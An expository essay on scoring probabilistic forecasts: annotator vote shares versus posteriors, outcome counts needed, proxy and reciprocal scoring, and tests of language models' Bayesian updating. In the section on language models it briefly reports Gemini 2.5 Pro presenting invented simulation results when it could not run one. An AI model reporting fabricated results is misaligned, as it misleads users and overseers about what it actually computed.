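All these studies treat the distribution of annotators' labels as the target. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that this distribution is the ground truth, not a noisy estimate of something else. They reason that people who understand a task can legitimately disagree about it, as when one reader finds a request polite and another finds it neutral, and that a single label then misrepresents the item. They add that developers should train classifiers on label distributions, since classifiers already produce them.

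Singh and colleagues compared training on votes with training on majority labels for ChaosNLI, a set of messages rated for politeness, and a selection from CIFAR-10H with many ambiguous images. Training on votes improved accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% but did not significantly change accuracy on the other two datasets. It reduced the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the votes on all three. They report an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions calculated from their figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

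These results don't support the claim about truth, because a model trained on votes should be better at predicting votes even if most annotators were mistaken. The claim depends on whether there is a fact that the annotators are trying to find. A request may be exactly as polite as people think it is, but a growth is malignant or benign whatever doctors say.

### The share of doctors who say "malignant"

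Suppose each doctor is right about 70% of growths, whether malignant or benign, and that doctors make their mistakes independently. Ten doctors look at a scan, and seven say "malignant". Each "malignant" vote multiplies the odds of malignancy by 7/3, and each "benign" vote divides them by 7/3. Together, the ten votes multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The probability of malignancy also depends on how common malignant growths are in the clinic.

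| Malignant growths in the clinic | Share of votes for "malignant" | Probability that this growth is malignant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Asking more doctors doesn't make the vote share match the right probability. In a very large panel, about 70% would say "malignant" for every malignant growth and about 30% for every benign one. Every growth with a 70% share would then be malignant, so the right probability would be 1. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for annotators who err independently. As the number of annotators grows, vote shares become calibrated to the true label only if the annotators' average accuracy approaches 100%. The Bayesian posterior given the votes is calibrated for any number of annotators, as long as its assumptions about them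 are correct.

Real doctors' mistakes aren't independent, because they look at the same scan. Suppose ten doctors all correctly judge that a growth has a 70% chance of being malignant. If they can only answer yes or no, all ten will probably say yes, and the share of yes votes will be 100%. Each vote records only whether a doctor's probability passed a threshold, so the share can be higher or lower than the right probability, and the votes alone don't show which.

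Singer and colleagues compared annotators' vote shares with reference answers in 39 datasets. The shares were generally underconfident, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.0%. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 method estimates each annotator's error rates and computes a posterior for the true label. It was generally overconfident, with an average ECE of 13.6%, probably in part because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Temperature scaling on items with known answers reduced the method's average ECE to 5.9%, but reduced that of the vote shares only to 10.6%.

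The same confusion can spoil a model. Suppose 10% of growths in a clinic are malignant. The doctors who are right 70% of the time will call 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34% of them malignant, and a model that matches the votes will on average forecast 34%. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct for this by changing the labels. If a is the probability that an annotator says "malignant" about a benign growth and b the probability for a malignant one, they replace each vote A (1 for "malignant", 0 for "benign") with

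U = (A − a) / (b − a).

Here a is 0.3 and b is 0.7, so a "malignant" vote becomes 1.75 and a "benign" vote becomes −0.75. Across all votes, these values average 0.34 × 1.75 − 0.66 × 0.75 = 0.10, the true rate, although neither value is itself a probability. A corrected vote is therefore a noisy but unbiased substitute for the biopsy result. If the error rates are unknown, analysts can estimate them from how often three or more annotators agree, but only if the annotators' mistakes are independent and equally common at every level of the model's forecast.

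Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four datasets with known answers and simulated annotators. On three of them, adjusting a model's forecasts bin by bin to match the average vote increased its error against the real answers. On the mortgage data, for example, the error rose from 6.4% to 11.4%, while adjusting to corrected votes reduced it to 0.8%. They also used real people's votes on whether photographs showed animals or vehicles. Adjusting the forecasts to match those votes cut the error against the votes from 2.8% to 0.45% but increased the error against the original labels. Tao and colleagues would count that adjustment as a success, because their target is the vote of a random annotator, which they call the "true label".

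In their simulation, each dermatologist says "melanoma" with probability 73% when the consensus diagnosis for an image is melanoma. A model that gives melanoma a probability of 73% for such an image has no error by their measure. But if the consensus is correct, the lesion is certainly a melanoma, and 73% is the probability that a dermatologist will say so.

### When to use the share

The share of annotators who choose a label is the right target when the question is how people will respond. For example, a website may want to know how many of its users would find a comment insulting. If the event is "a randomly chosen user finds this insulting", its probability is the share of all users who would, and one random user's answer is an outcome. When the question is about a fact that the annotators could be wrong about, their votes are only evidence, and the target should be the fact itself or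 its posterior probability given the evidence. Leznik's rule of accepting any probability as a label does not distinguish between these cases. Some datasets can serve both purposes. In CIFAR-10H, the votes on a blurry photograph show how it looks to people, but there is also a correct answer, which is the animal or vehicle that was photographed.

Even for questions about opinion, the annotators have to resemble the people whose opinions matter. Baan and colleagues warn that one set of votes can hide distinct groups. If everyone in one group finds a comment insulting and nobody in another group of the same size does, the combined share of 50% is wrong for both. The instructions matter too. ChaosNLI's annotators had to choose the best category when they felt uncertain, so someone who was 60% sure counted the same as someone who was certain. The instructions also warned that an automatic check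 would estimate their accuracy and that a low estimate might disqualify them, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say.

With few votes, the observed share may not even be the best forecast of the next vote. In the clinic where 1% of growths are malignant, the growth that seven of ten doctors called malignant has a 23% probability of being malignant. The probability that an eleventh doctor will call it malignant is therefore 0.23 × 0.7 + 0.77 × 0.3 = 0.39, compared with an observed share of 0.7.

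## Few outcomes, and scoring against substitute probabilities

An outcome is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the posterior probability, so anyone who scores forecasts against outcomes needs many of them. Researchers can ask a hundred people to label the same photograph, but they get only one result from an election. When outcomes are too few or will arrive too late, some researchers instead score forecasts against a substitute probability, such as the average forecast of a crowd.

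### How many outcomes a comparison takes

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities a and b, and the outcome is y. The difference between their Brier penalties is

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2y(a − b).

Only the outcome y depends on luck. If the posterior is p, y has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 2|a − b|√(p(1 − p)). For coins that have landed heads once, and forecasts of 0.8 and 0.68, that standard deviation is 0.112. The average difference, which reflects the forecasts' quality, is only 0.0144, so on a single toss the standard deviation due to luck is about eight times as large.

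Researchers often plan a study so that it has a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equally good forecasters, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The average difference must then be about 2.8 times its standard error, which requires

n = (2.8 × 0.112 / 0.0144)² ≈ 475

independent tosses. With 240 tosses, where the average difference is twice its standard error, the study would miss it about half the time.

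If one forecast is exactly right and the other is off by d, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 31.4 × p(1 − p)/d². A judge who could see each coin's chance would replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the chance, 0.0576, and would need about 125 coins. A judge who knows the posterior needs only one comparison.

Halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number of outcomes needed. The number is also large when both forecasters are wrong by similar amounts, as in the last row below.

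| Forecasts compared | Posterior | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.68 | 0.68 | 475 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 660 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 3,140 |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.68 | 4,270 |

### Election forecasts

The United States elects a president once every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take a better forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a worse one. In one calculation, the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, the probability FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden in its final 2020 forecast. A forecaster who always says 0.89 needs 28 years to reach that 95% chance against a rival who always says 0.50, 492 years against one who says 0.80, and 2,588 years against one who says 0.85.

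These numbers come from the Brier score, which gives the better result to whichever forecast is closer to the observed share of wins. The 0.89 forecaster is ahead of the 0.80 forecaster only while favourites have won more than 84.5% of elections. Being ahead is an easier standard than passing a significance test, which would take about 380 elections, or 1,500 years, for the same pair according to the formula above.

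Grimmer and colleagues report identical results for the average absolute error, but by their own formula this is a mistake. Under absolute error, a forecast of 0.89 beats every lower forecast once favourites have won more than half of the elections, and the probability of that is already 97% after three elections. Absolute error separates the forecasts quickly only because it rewards exaggeration, as it did with the coins.

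Each presidential election also produces a result in every state, but polling errors in one state tend to occur in others too. Suppose a forecaster's successes have a correlation of ρ between any two states in the same election. From the variance formula that Grimmer and colleagues give, N states are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.2, this is 4.6, and no number of extra states or counties could raise it above 5. They also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating it as the truth. Judged by Brier scores in the states, it took 21 elections to distinguish this model from *The Economist*'s. Judged by squared errors in the electoral college vote, it took 302.

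The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecasts, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that forecasts shouldn't be scored only on wins and losses, because forecasters also predict the margin of victory. A coin-flip forecast would have been ridiculous in 1984 or 1996, and the margins show this much more clearly than the winners do. But he agrees that accuracy alone can't rank the reasonable forecasts. Results can only rule out bad ones, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016.

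Suppose one forecaster always makes the correct prediction of the margin of victory, and another always predicts 1 percentage point too much for the favourite. Actual margins vary around the correct prediction with a standard deviation of 4 points. A judge who scores squared errors in the margin needs about 500 elections to tell the forecasters apart. A judge who scores only wins and losses needs about 800 if the elections are toss-ups and about 2,000 if the favourite has a 90% chance of winning. Using margins therefore reduces the number of elections needed, especially in one-sided races, but 500 elections held every four years would still take 2,000 years.

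### More questions for AI forecasters

Researchers who test AI models can write more questions instead of waiting for more elections. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in which AI agents search the web, write forecasting questions and later look up the answers.

The system produced 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, with answers due by the end of the year. The agents resolved 436 as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five. Among the models of that time, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. The gap between the first two is about the same as the 0.0144 in the coin example, so detecting it would take hundreds of questions even if the two models' forecasts usually differed by only 0.12.

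However, the questions are not fully independent. The set included 121 about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. An AI judge found that questions on the same topic were mostly about different things, but one breakdown in negotiations could still determine the outcomes of many of them.

The recorded answers are also sometimes wrong. An expert checked 100 questions and found two with the wrong answer and two that the system should have annulled. If 2% of answers are reversed at random, events with a probability of 5% will appear to happen 6.8% of the time, and the best-scoring forecast will be 6.8%. Automation has made outcomes easier to collect, but it has also introduced a small bias that more questions won't remove.

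This approach works only for questions that resolve soon. Nobody can use it today to score forecasts about 2050 or about what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted.

### What a substitute must satisfy

The easiest substitute to obtain is the forecaster's own probability. Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* considers comparing a forecaster's actual Brier score with the score the forecaster should expect if every forecast is right. For a forecast f, the expected score is f(1 − f). If the posterior is p, the actual score will exceed this on average by

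(p − f)(1 − 2f).

This is 0 when f equals p, but also when f is 0.5, so someone who says 50% to every question will always get the score they expect. A forecaster who says 0.6 when the posterior is 0.68 will do better than they expect. The comparison is useful for spotting overconfidence, but it is easy to cheat if used as a score.

A better substitute comes from someone else. Call it a *proxy*, t, and suppose that among cases with posterior p, its average is p + β, where β is the bias. The expected squared distance between a forecast f and the proxy is

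(f − p − β)² + Var(t).

The variance is the same for every forecast, so the best forecast to report is p + β. If β is 0, this is the posterior, however noisy the proxy is. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that the squared distance from a proxy is a strictly proper score exactly when the proxy is unbiased in this sense. The ordinary Brier score is a special case, because an outcome is an unbiased proxy that is always 0 or 1.

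A biased proxy can still rank two forecasters correctly. Suppose one reports the right probability, p, and the other reports p + d, with d above 0. If the proxy's bias towards p + d is β, their expected penalties, leaving out the variance, are β² and (d − β)². The first is smaller only if β is less than d/2. For forecasts of 0.68 and 0.8, the bias must therefore be below 0.06. A bias in the opposite direction would leave this ranking correct, but if it exceeded 0.04, the proxy would rank a third forecaster who said 0.6 above the one who said 0.68.

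A good enough proxy can save a lot of time. The figures in the table apply to a proxy with a standard deviation of 0.1 and errors that are independent from question to question.

| Target for comparing 0.68 with 0.8, when 0.68 is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Posterior | 1 |
| Unbiased proxy | 22 |
| Proxy with a bias of 0.03 towards 0.8 | 87 |
| Chance | 125 |
| Realisation | 475 |
| Proxy with a bias of more than 0.06 towards 0.8 | More questions favour the wrong forecaster |

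### Crowd forecasts as proxies

Witkowski and colleagues used the average forecast of a crowd as their proxy, after moving it away from one half. If m is the average, the *extremized mean* is

m^α / (m^α + (1 − m)^α),

where α is at least 1. The adjustment is necessary because a plain average is too cautious when forecasters have different information. In their example, two people have each seen a different toss of the same coin land heads, and setting α to 1.56 turns their average of 0.68 into the right forecast, 0.765. If both people had seen the same toss, no adjustment would be right, so the best α depends on how much information the forecasters share.

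Witkowski and colleagues tested the proxy on data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of world events for the US intelligence services, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election. The data covered 426 forecasters and 98 questions. They set α to 2, which had worked well in earlier seasons. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common, they drew two separate sets of questions. They used the outcomes on one set of 30 questions to determine which forecaster was better, then checked how often scores on the other set, which had between 1 and 30 questions, picked the same person.

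Scoring on even 30 outcomes often identifies the wrong forecaster as better. Two sets of 30 outcomes agreed on the winner only 71% of the time. If each set is right with probability c, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so c is about 0.82. By a similar calculation, scoring on 30 proxy values identifies the better forecaster with probability 0.73. The proxy did slightly better than outcomes with up to four questions and worse with five or more, as one would expect from a target with less noise but some bias.

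Other studies found that people with good proxy scores tend to be accurate. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) asked people to forecast the same events at the same times, so that nobody could gain by answering later or choosing easier questions. The events included the 2020 US presidential election, the price of bitcoin and the number of new Covid cases. The main analysis covered 175 people who forecast 11 events five times each, at three-week intervals.

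Their main measure was the *expected Brier score*, which is the average of a forecaster's possible Brier scores, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. When forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions, this measure ranks them exactly as their squared distance from the crowd's probabilities does, because the rest of the score is the same for everyone.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report a correlation of 0.66 between proxy scores and actual Brier scores on the same events. When the researchers split the events into two groups in every possible way, proxy scores on one group had an average correlation of about 0.43 with accuracy on the other. Atanasov and Himmelstein also analysed 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. Proxy scores on half of the questions had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other half. Accuracy on one half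 had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on the other, while a combined score on intelligence tests had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy.

The scores seem better at identifying bad forecasters than at choosing among good ones. According to *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a set of slides on the experiment, their main benefit is filtering out people who make large errors. A single forecaster with a good proxy score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group, but choosing forecasters this way didn't make large groups more accurate.

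The Good Judgment Project scored forecasters on outcomes, so they had no reason to copy the crowd. If an organiser paid them for being close to the crowd's forecast, anyone who could see that forecast would get a perfect score by repeating it. The correlations therefore don't show that proxy scores would still work if forecasters were rewarded for them.

### Correcting for a biased reference

Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start from a reference answer that they assume is sometimes wrong, and correct the score for its errors. Suppose the reference says yes or no and has the same error rate e for both. The corrected penalty is

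[(1 − e) × penalty if the reference is right − e × penalty if it is wrong] / (1 − 2e).

For a forecast of 0.68 and a reference with a 30% error rate, the ordinary Brier penalties are 0.1024 if the event happens and 0.4624 if it doesn't. The corrected penalty is −0.168 when the reference is yes and 0.732 when it is no. If the event happened, the reference is yes 70% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.7 × (−0.168) + 0.3 × 0.732 = 0.102, the same as the ordinary penalty. The average also equals the ordinary penalty if the event didn't happen. The correction uses the same idea as correcting doctors' votes for their error rates, but it works for any proper scoring rule.

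The correction removes the bias but adds noise. With one such reference answer per question, a judge would need about 3,300 questions to separate 0.8 from 0.68, seven times as many as with real outcomes. However, the judge doesn't have to wait for the outcomes.

Liu and colleagues obtain the reference from another forecaster's report and estimate its error rates from the pattern of agreement among forecasters. They need many similar questions and must know which answer is more common overall. Without knowing the more common answer, they couldn't distinguish a crowd that is usually right from one that is usually wrong about events with the opposite answers. Under their assumptions, honest reporting is the best strategy for anyone who uses the same strategy on every question. In tests on 14 sets of human forecasts, their scores reflected true accuracy better than those from other methods that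 don't use outcomes.

They also assume that forecasters' beliefs are independent once the outcome is fixed. This is doubtful for forecasters who read the same news, as it is for doctors who look at the same scan. If the forecasters all copy one mistaken article, they will agree perfectly, and the method will underestimate how often they are wrong.

### Asking forecasters to predict each other

In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters know that the judge will compare them with other forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with good records into separate teams and reward each person for predicting another team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

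They acknowledge that forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. In their example, three people predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three will always do the careful work, the others have to do it too in order to win.

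In the first study, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. They offered prizes to one group for being close to the actual values, and to another for being close to the forecasts of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the control group, they awarded prizes by lottery.

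| Group | Median error, relative to the control group's average |
|---|---|
| Prizes for closeness to actual values | −0.53 |
| Prizes for closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations, and lower is better. The first two groups did equally well, and both beat the control group. The study therefore supports reciprocal scoring as a way to make people try harder, at least when they believe the people they have to predict are experts.

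A second measure used five percentiles of each person's forecast, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on it than the group scored on actual values. However, this measure, the sum of the squared distances between the percentiles and the true value, isn't a proper score. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone whose percentiles for a temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees. If the temperature is 75 degrees, the penalty is 1,125. Someone who entered 80 five times, as if certain, would get a penalty of only 125. The difference between the groups could therefore reflect how widely they spread their percentiles rather than how well they forecast.

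The second study had no outcomes for most of its questions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 different policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both ranked a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top, and the median forecasts implied that it would save over 40,000 lives that year.

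Agreement between the teams doesn't show that their rankings were right, because both could consult the same epidemiological models and news. The two forecasts without a policy change did have outcomes. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two related outcomes are too few to discredit the forecasters, but they show that two teams can agree closely and both be far from what happens.

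Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters, in an anonymous survey, whether they had always reported their exact beliefs. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by an average of 15%.

### The forecaster who knows more than the crowd

All of these methods can penalise a forecaster for being better informed, as can a posterior that leaves out the secret mark. Suppose the crowd says 0.68 after one head, while one forecaster has also read the mark and says 0.8 or 0.2. The informed forecaster's expected Brier score is better than the crowd's by 0.0576 when judged by outcomes, but worse by the same amount when judged by distance from the crowd's forecast. The crowd's forecast is unbiased for people who know only about the first toss, but not for someone who has also read the mark.

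Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a similar problem, in which 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters rely on the same information and make the same forecast, while the twentieth has a different source and disagrees. The crowd's average mostly reflects the information the 19 share. One could measure how much the twentieth adds to the crowd's accuracy, but only after the outcomes are known.

Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss useful information. Suppose a forecaster finds an untranslated article and thinks each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the article. This assumes that whoever finds it shares it and convinces the team. But if each person has only a 1% chance of finding the article, the whole team will miss it about 61% of the time, and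 the forecaster will usually do better by ignoring it. Reciprocal scoring is therefore least suitable for the rare insights that would be most valuable.

Another reply is to use the crowd's forecast from a later date. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that nothing in the definition of a proxy score requires the two forecasts to be simultaneous. Suppose the later crowd knows everything in the forecaster's information set I, as well as whatever has happened since, and reports the right posterior t for its own information J. By the tower rule,

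E[t | I] = E[ E[Y | J] | I ] = E[Y | I].

The later forecast is then an unbiased proxy for the earlier posterior. For example, a forecaster who has seen one head gives 0.68 for the third toss. After the second toss, the crowd will say 0.765 with probability 0.68 and 0.5 with probability 0.32, which averages 0.68. A judge who scored against the crowd's forecast would need about 33 coins to distinguish 0.8 from 0.68, compared with 475 if the judge waited for the third toss.

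This could help with long-range questions on prediction markets, where prices change for years before the event. The economist Rajiv Sethi, whose work Gelman discusses, tests election models by having a virtual trader act on each model's forecasts and measuring the trader's profits as market prices change. A benchmark for AI models could likewise score an unresolved question against a later price. It should not use the price on the day of the forecast, because a model could look that up and repeat it.

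A later crowd may still not know what the informed forecaster knew. If nobody else reads the mark, the crowd can only learn about the coin from further tosses. Its forecasts are on average still closer to 0.68 than to the informed forecaster's numbers after one or two more tosses, but not after three. If a question will never resolve and no new evidence will appear, the crowd can't learn what the informed forecaster knew, and a score based on its forecasts can't distinguish a forecaster who knows more from one who is wrong.

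## Tests in which the exact posterior can be computed

A judge who can compute the posterior, as in the case of the box of coins, needs neither outcomes nor a crowd. For a real election or a real scan, computing it would require the right prior and the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, and usually nobody has either. Ferrer and Ramos therefore objected that true posteriors exist only in simulations. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that ordinary text also comes with no true posterior against which to check a language model.

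In a simulated test, the experimenter chooses a prior over some hidden states and the probability of each piece of evidence in each state, then draws a state and its evidence at random. Because these probabilities are known, Bayes' theorem gives the exact posterior, as it did in Leznik's simulation.

### Why training on outcomes leads to the posterior

A model can learn to give the posterior without ever seeing one. Suppose engineers train a network to predict the second toss of coins from the box after seeing the first. The training data contain only heads and tails, and the penalty is the logarithmic score, which engineers call cross-entropy. If the network gives heads a probability of q whenever the first toss was heads, its average penalty in those cases is

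−0.68 ln q − 0.32 ln(1 − q).

This is lowest at q = 0.68, so training pushes the network towards 0.68.

Agarwal and colleagues give the general result. Let θ be the hidden state, c the examples seen so far, x the new case and y its outcome. The average logarithmic penalty is lowest when the model's forecast is

q(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c) dθ.

This calculation is the same as the one for the coins. It averages the probability of the outcome across the states, weighting each state by its posterior probability. The proof uses no property of the logarithmic score except that it is strictly proper, so the Brier score, which is also strictly proper, would lead to the same forecast.

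The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the answer. The network also learns its prior from the training data, so one trained on equal numbers of both coins will still output 0.68 if someone switches to a box of mostly 0.2 coins.

To see how close real networks get to the exact posterior, Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In one task, every sequence used a new secret code that paired 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After the network has seen ten pairs, each of the ten unused outputs has a posterior probability of 0.1 for the next input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes and training used only 100,000, so the network couldn't memorise them all. In another task, the network had to follow a process that moved at random among five hidden states, with new probabilities in every sequence.

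On new sequences, the average KL divergence between network and posterior was 0.0008 for the codes and 0.0001 for the hidden process. The paper also gives the average total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) as 0.027 and 0.018. These results are inconsistent, because the KL figures imply distances of at most 0.020 and 0.007. Even if the larger distances are correct, the network was within about 3 percentage points of the posterior on average. Simpler networks of similar size did far worse, so the choice of network matters as well as the penalty.

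### Language models that receive the whole problem

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested general-purpose language models that had not been trained on the task. The prompt contained the prior and all the relevant probabilities, and the models had to give the posterior.

In each of five invented worlds, a protein belonged to one of eight fictional classes. The model chose six experiments, one at a time, and after each result gave a probability for every class. One program computed the exact posterior from the same results. A second program chose its own experiments, so that the researchers could see how much harm poor updating did.

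None of the five open-weight models tested updated accurately when it had to answer without reasoning first. By the end, the program that chose its own experiments gave the true class, on average, at least 30 percentage points more probability than any of the models. Three of the models could also reason before answering. When they did, their KL divergence from the posterior stayed close to 0 through all six experiments, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

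A harder version required integrals with no exact solution, so the reference posterior was estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, correctly identified simulation as the method needed, but it had no way to run one and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its KL divergence fell close to 0.

A model's answers in one conversation may not match its answers in another. Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring above various ratings. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers broke the laws of probability in more than half the cases for almost every model and type of question. Within a single conversation, this happened in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 30 cases for Gemma 4. Comparing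 a model's answers with a posterior therefore tests its answers in one conversation, not a fixed set of beliefs.

### A language model and three market states

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gave language models less information. The test used 520 invented scenarios with three possible market states: Bull (favourable), Bear (weakening or mixed) and Crisis (severe stress). Dixon took the reference posteriors from a synthetic model of how each state produces evidence. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025 and 2024, received the prior, five statements about the market and a verbal definition of each state. They had to answer with one letter, and Dixon recorded the probability each model gave to each letter.

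A companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), gives one scenario in full. In it, earnings were strong, credit spreads tight, funding conditions normal, activity expanding and volatility elevated.

| | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reference posterior | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, raw | 0.026 | 0.974 | 0.00001 |
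| GPT-4.1-mini, recalibrated | 0.805 | 0.194 | 0.0007 |
| GPT-4o-mini, raw | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, recalibrated | 0.770 | 0.229 | 0.0009 |

The prior odds of Bull against Bear are 5 to 3 and the reference odds are 16 to 1. Under the synthetic model, this evidence is therefore 9.6 times as probable in a bull market as in a bear market. GPT-4.1-mini's raw odds were nearly 38 to 1 in favour of Bear. Dixon notes that two of the five statements, on funding and volatility, closely match the wording of the definition of Bear.

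This isn't necessarily an error of reasoning. The prompt contained no figures for calculating the 9.6, so the reference posterior uses information that the language models didn't have. The models were also asked for a letter rather than a probability. A forecaster who thought Bull had a 60% chance would choose Bull every time, so the letter probabilities, like doctors' yes-or-no votes, may differ from credences.

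Dixon treats the letter probabilities as measurements and converts them with a linear formula, fitted on 240 scenarios, that predicts the logarithms of the reference odds from the logarithms of the raw odds. In the example above, which was not used for fitting, the formula raised GPT-4.1-mini's probability for Bull from 0.026 to 0.805. The increase was probably due to the tiny probability for Crisis, which suggests that the evidence was good. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference fell from 0.521 to 0.022, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693 for distributions with no overlap.

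GPT-4.1-mini's raw probabilities did change with the evidence. Another scenario differed only in that funding was easy instead of normal. The reference probability of Bull was 0.993, and the model gave 0.349. Its raw figures for Bull were much too low in both scenarios, but the figure was higher in the scenario with better news.

| Result on 100 new scenarios | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
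| Average divergence, raw | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Average divergence, recalibrated | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Most probable state correct, raw | 65% | 72% |
| Most probable state correct, recalibrated | 81% | 80% |

Dixon also gave each recalibrated forecast a margin of error designed to include the reference posterior 90% of the time. The margin included it in 94 scenarios for the first model and 90 for the second. The entropy of the letter probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the reference posterior before recalibration, but the correlation was 0.74 afterwards.

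Recalibration can't restore information that the letter probabilities have lost. If two scenarios have different evidence but produce the same letter probabilities, they get the same recalibrated forecast, which at best equals the average of their posteriors. Asking the same question again would hardly help, because variation between repeated answers made up less than 2% of the remaining squared error. The order of the prompt also affected the results, although it doesn't change the posterior. When Dixon put the evidence before the definitions, the results moved by more than the permitted margin in 29% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 19% for GPT-4o-mini. Rewording the prompt moved them that far in only 6% and 0% of cases.

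### Plug-in predictions for patients

A calculator that estimates a patient's risk usually relies on one equation. Statisticians choose the coefficients that best fit the data, and the calculator uses them as if they were certain. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) compares these *plug-in* predictions with the *posterior mean*, which averages the predicted risk over all plausible coefficients, weighted by their posterior probability. The exaggerating forecaster in the coin example makes a plug-in prediction. After one head, the coin is most probably a 0.8 coin, so this forecaster says 0.8, while the posterior mean is 0.68.

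Most of these calculators convert a score into a probability with a logistic curve. If a patient's score is 2, the predicted risk is 0.88. But if the score is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average risk is (0.73 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.84. The posterior mean is usually closer to one half than the risk predicted from a single score, and the difference can affect treatment. In one example, a 61-year-old patient's estimated risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack rises from 3.6% to 4.0%, and 4.0% could be the threshold for treating him.

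Sadatsafavi and Riley first used records from a trial of heart-attack treatments, covering 40,830 patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted models with seven predictors to random samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 patients and tested the predictions on the other patients, repeating this 500 times for each sample size. Their main measure was *net benefit*, which rewards treating patients who would otherwise die and penalizes unnecessary treatment.

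With samples of 500 and a rule of treating anyone with a risk of at least 2%, the posterior mean raised the average net benefit from 0.0253 to 0.0303. The gain was largest in small samples. With a flat prior, which treats all coefficient values as equally likely, the posterior mean from 250 patients did as well as the plug-in prediction from about 520.

They then ran 4,500 simulations with invented patients. They knew each patient's true probability, so they could score forecasts by expected squared error, which doesn't depend on the luck of a sampled outcome. The gains were smaller here, and at the highest of three treatment thresholds the plug-in predictions did slightly better.

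This doesn't contradict the argument for the posterior mean, because the posteriors Sadatsafavi and Riley computed were not exact for the process that generated the data. They drew the true coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which none of the models in their reported results used as a prior, and many of the models also had the wrong number of predictors.

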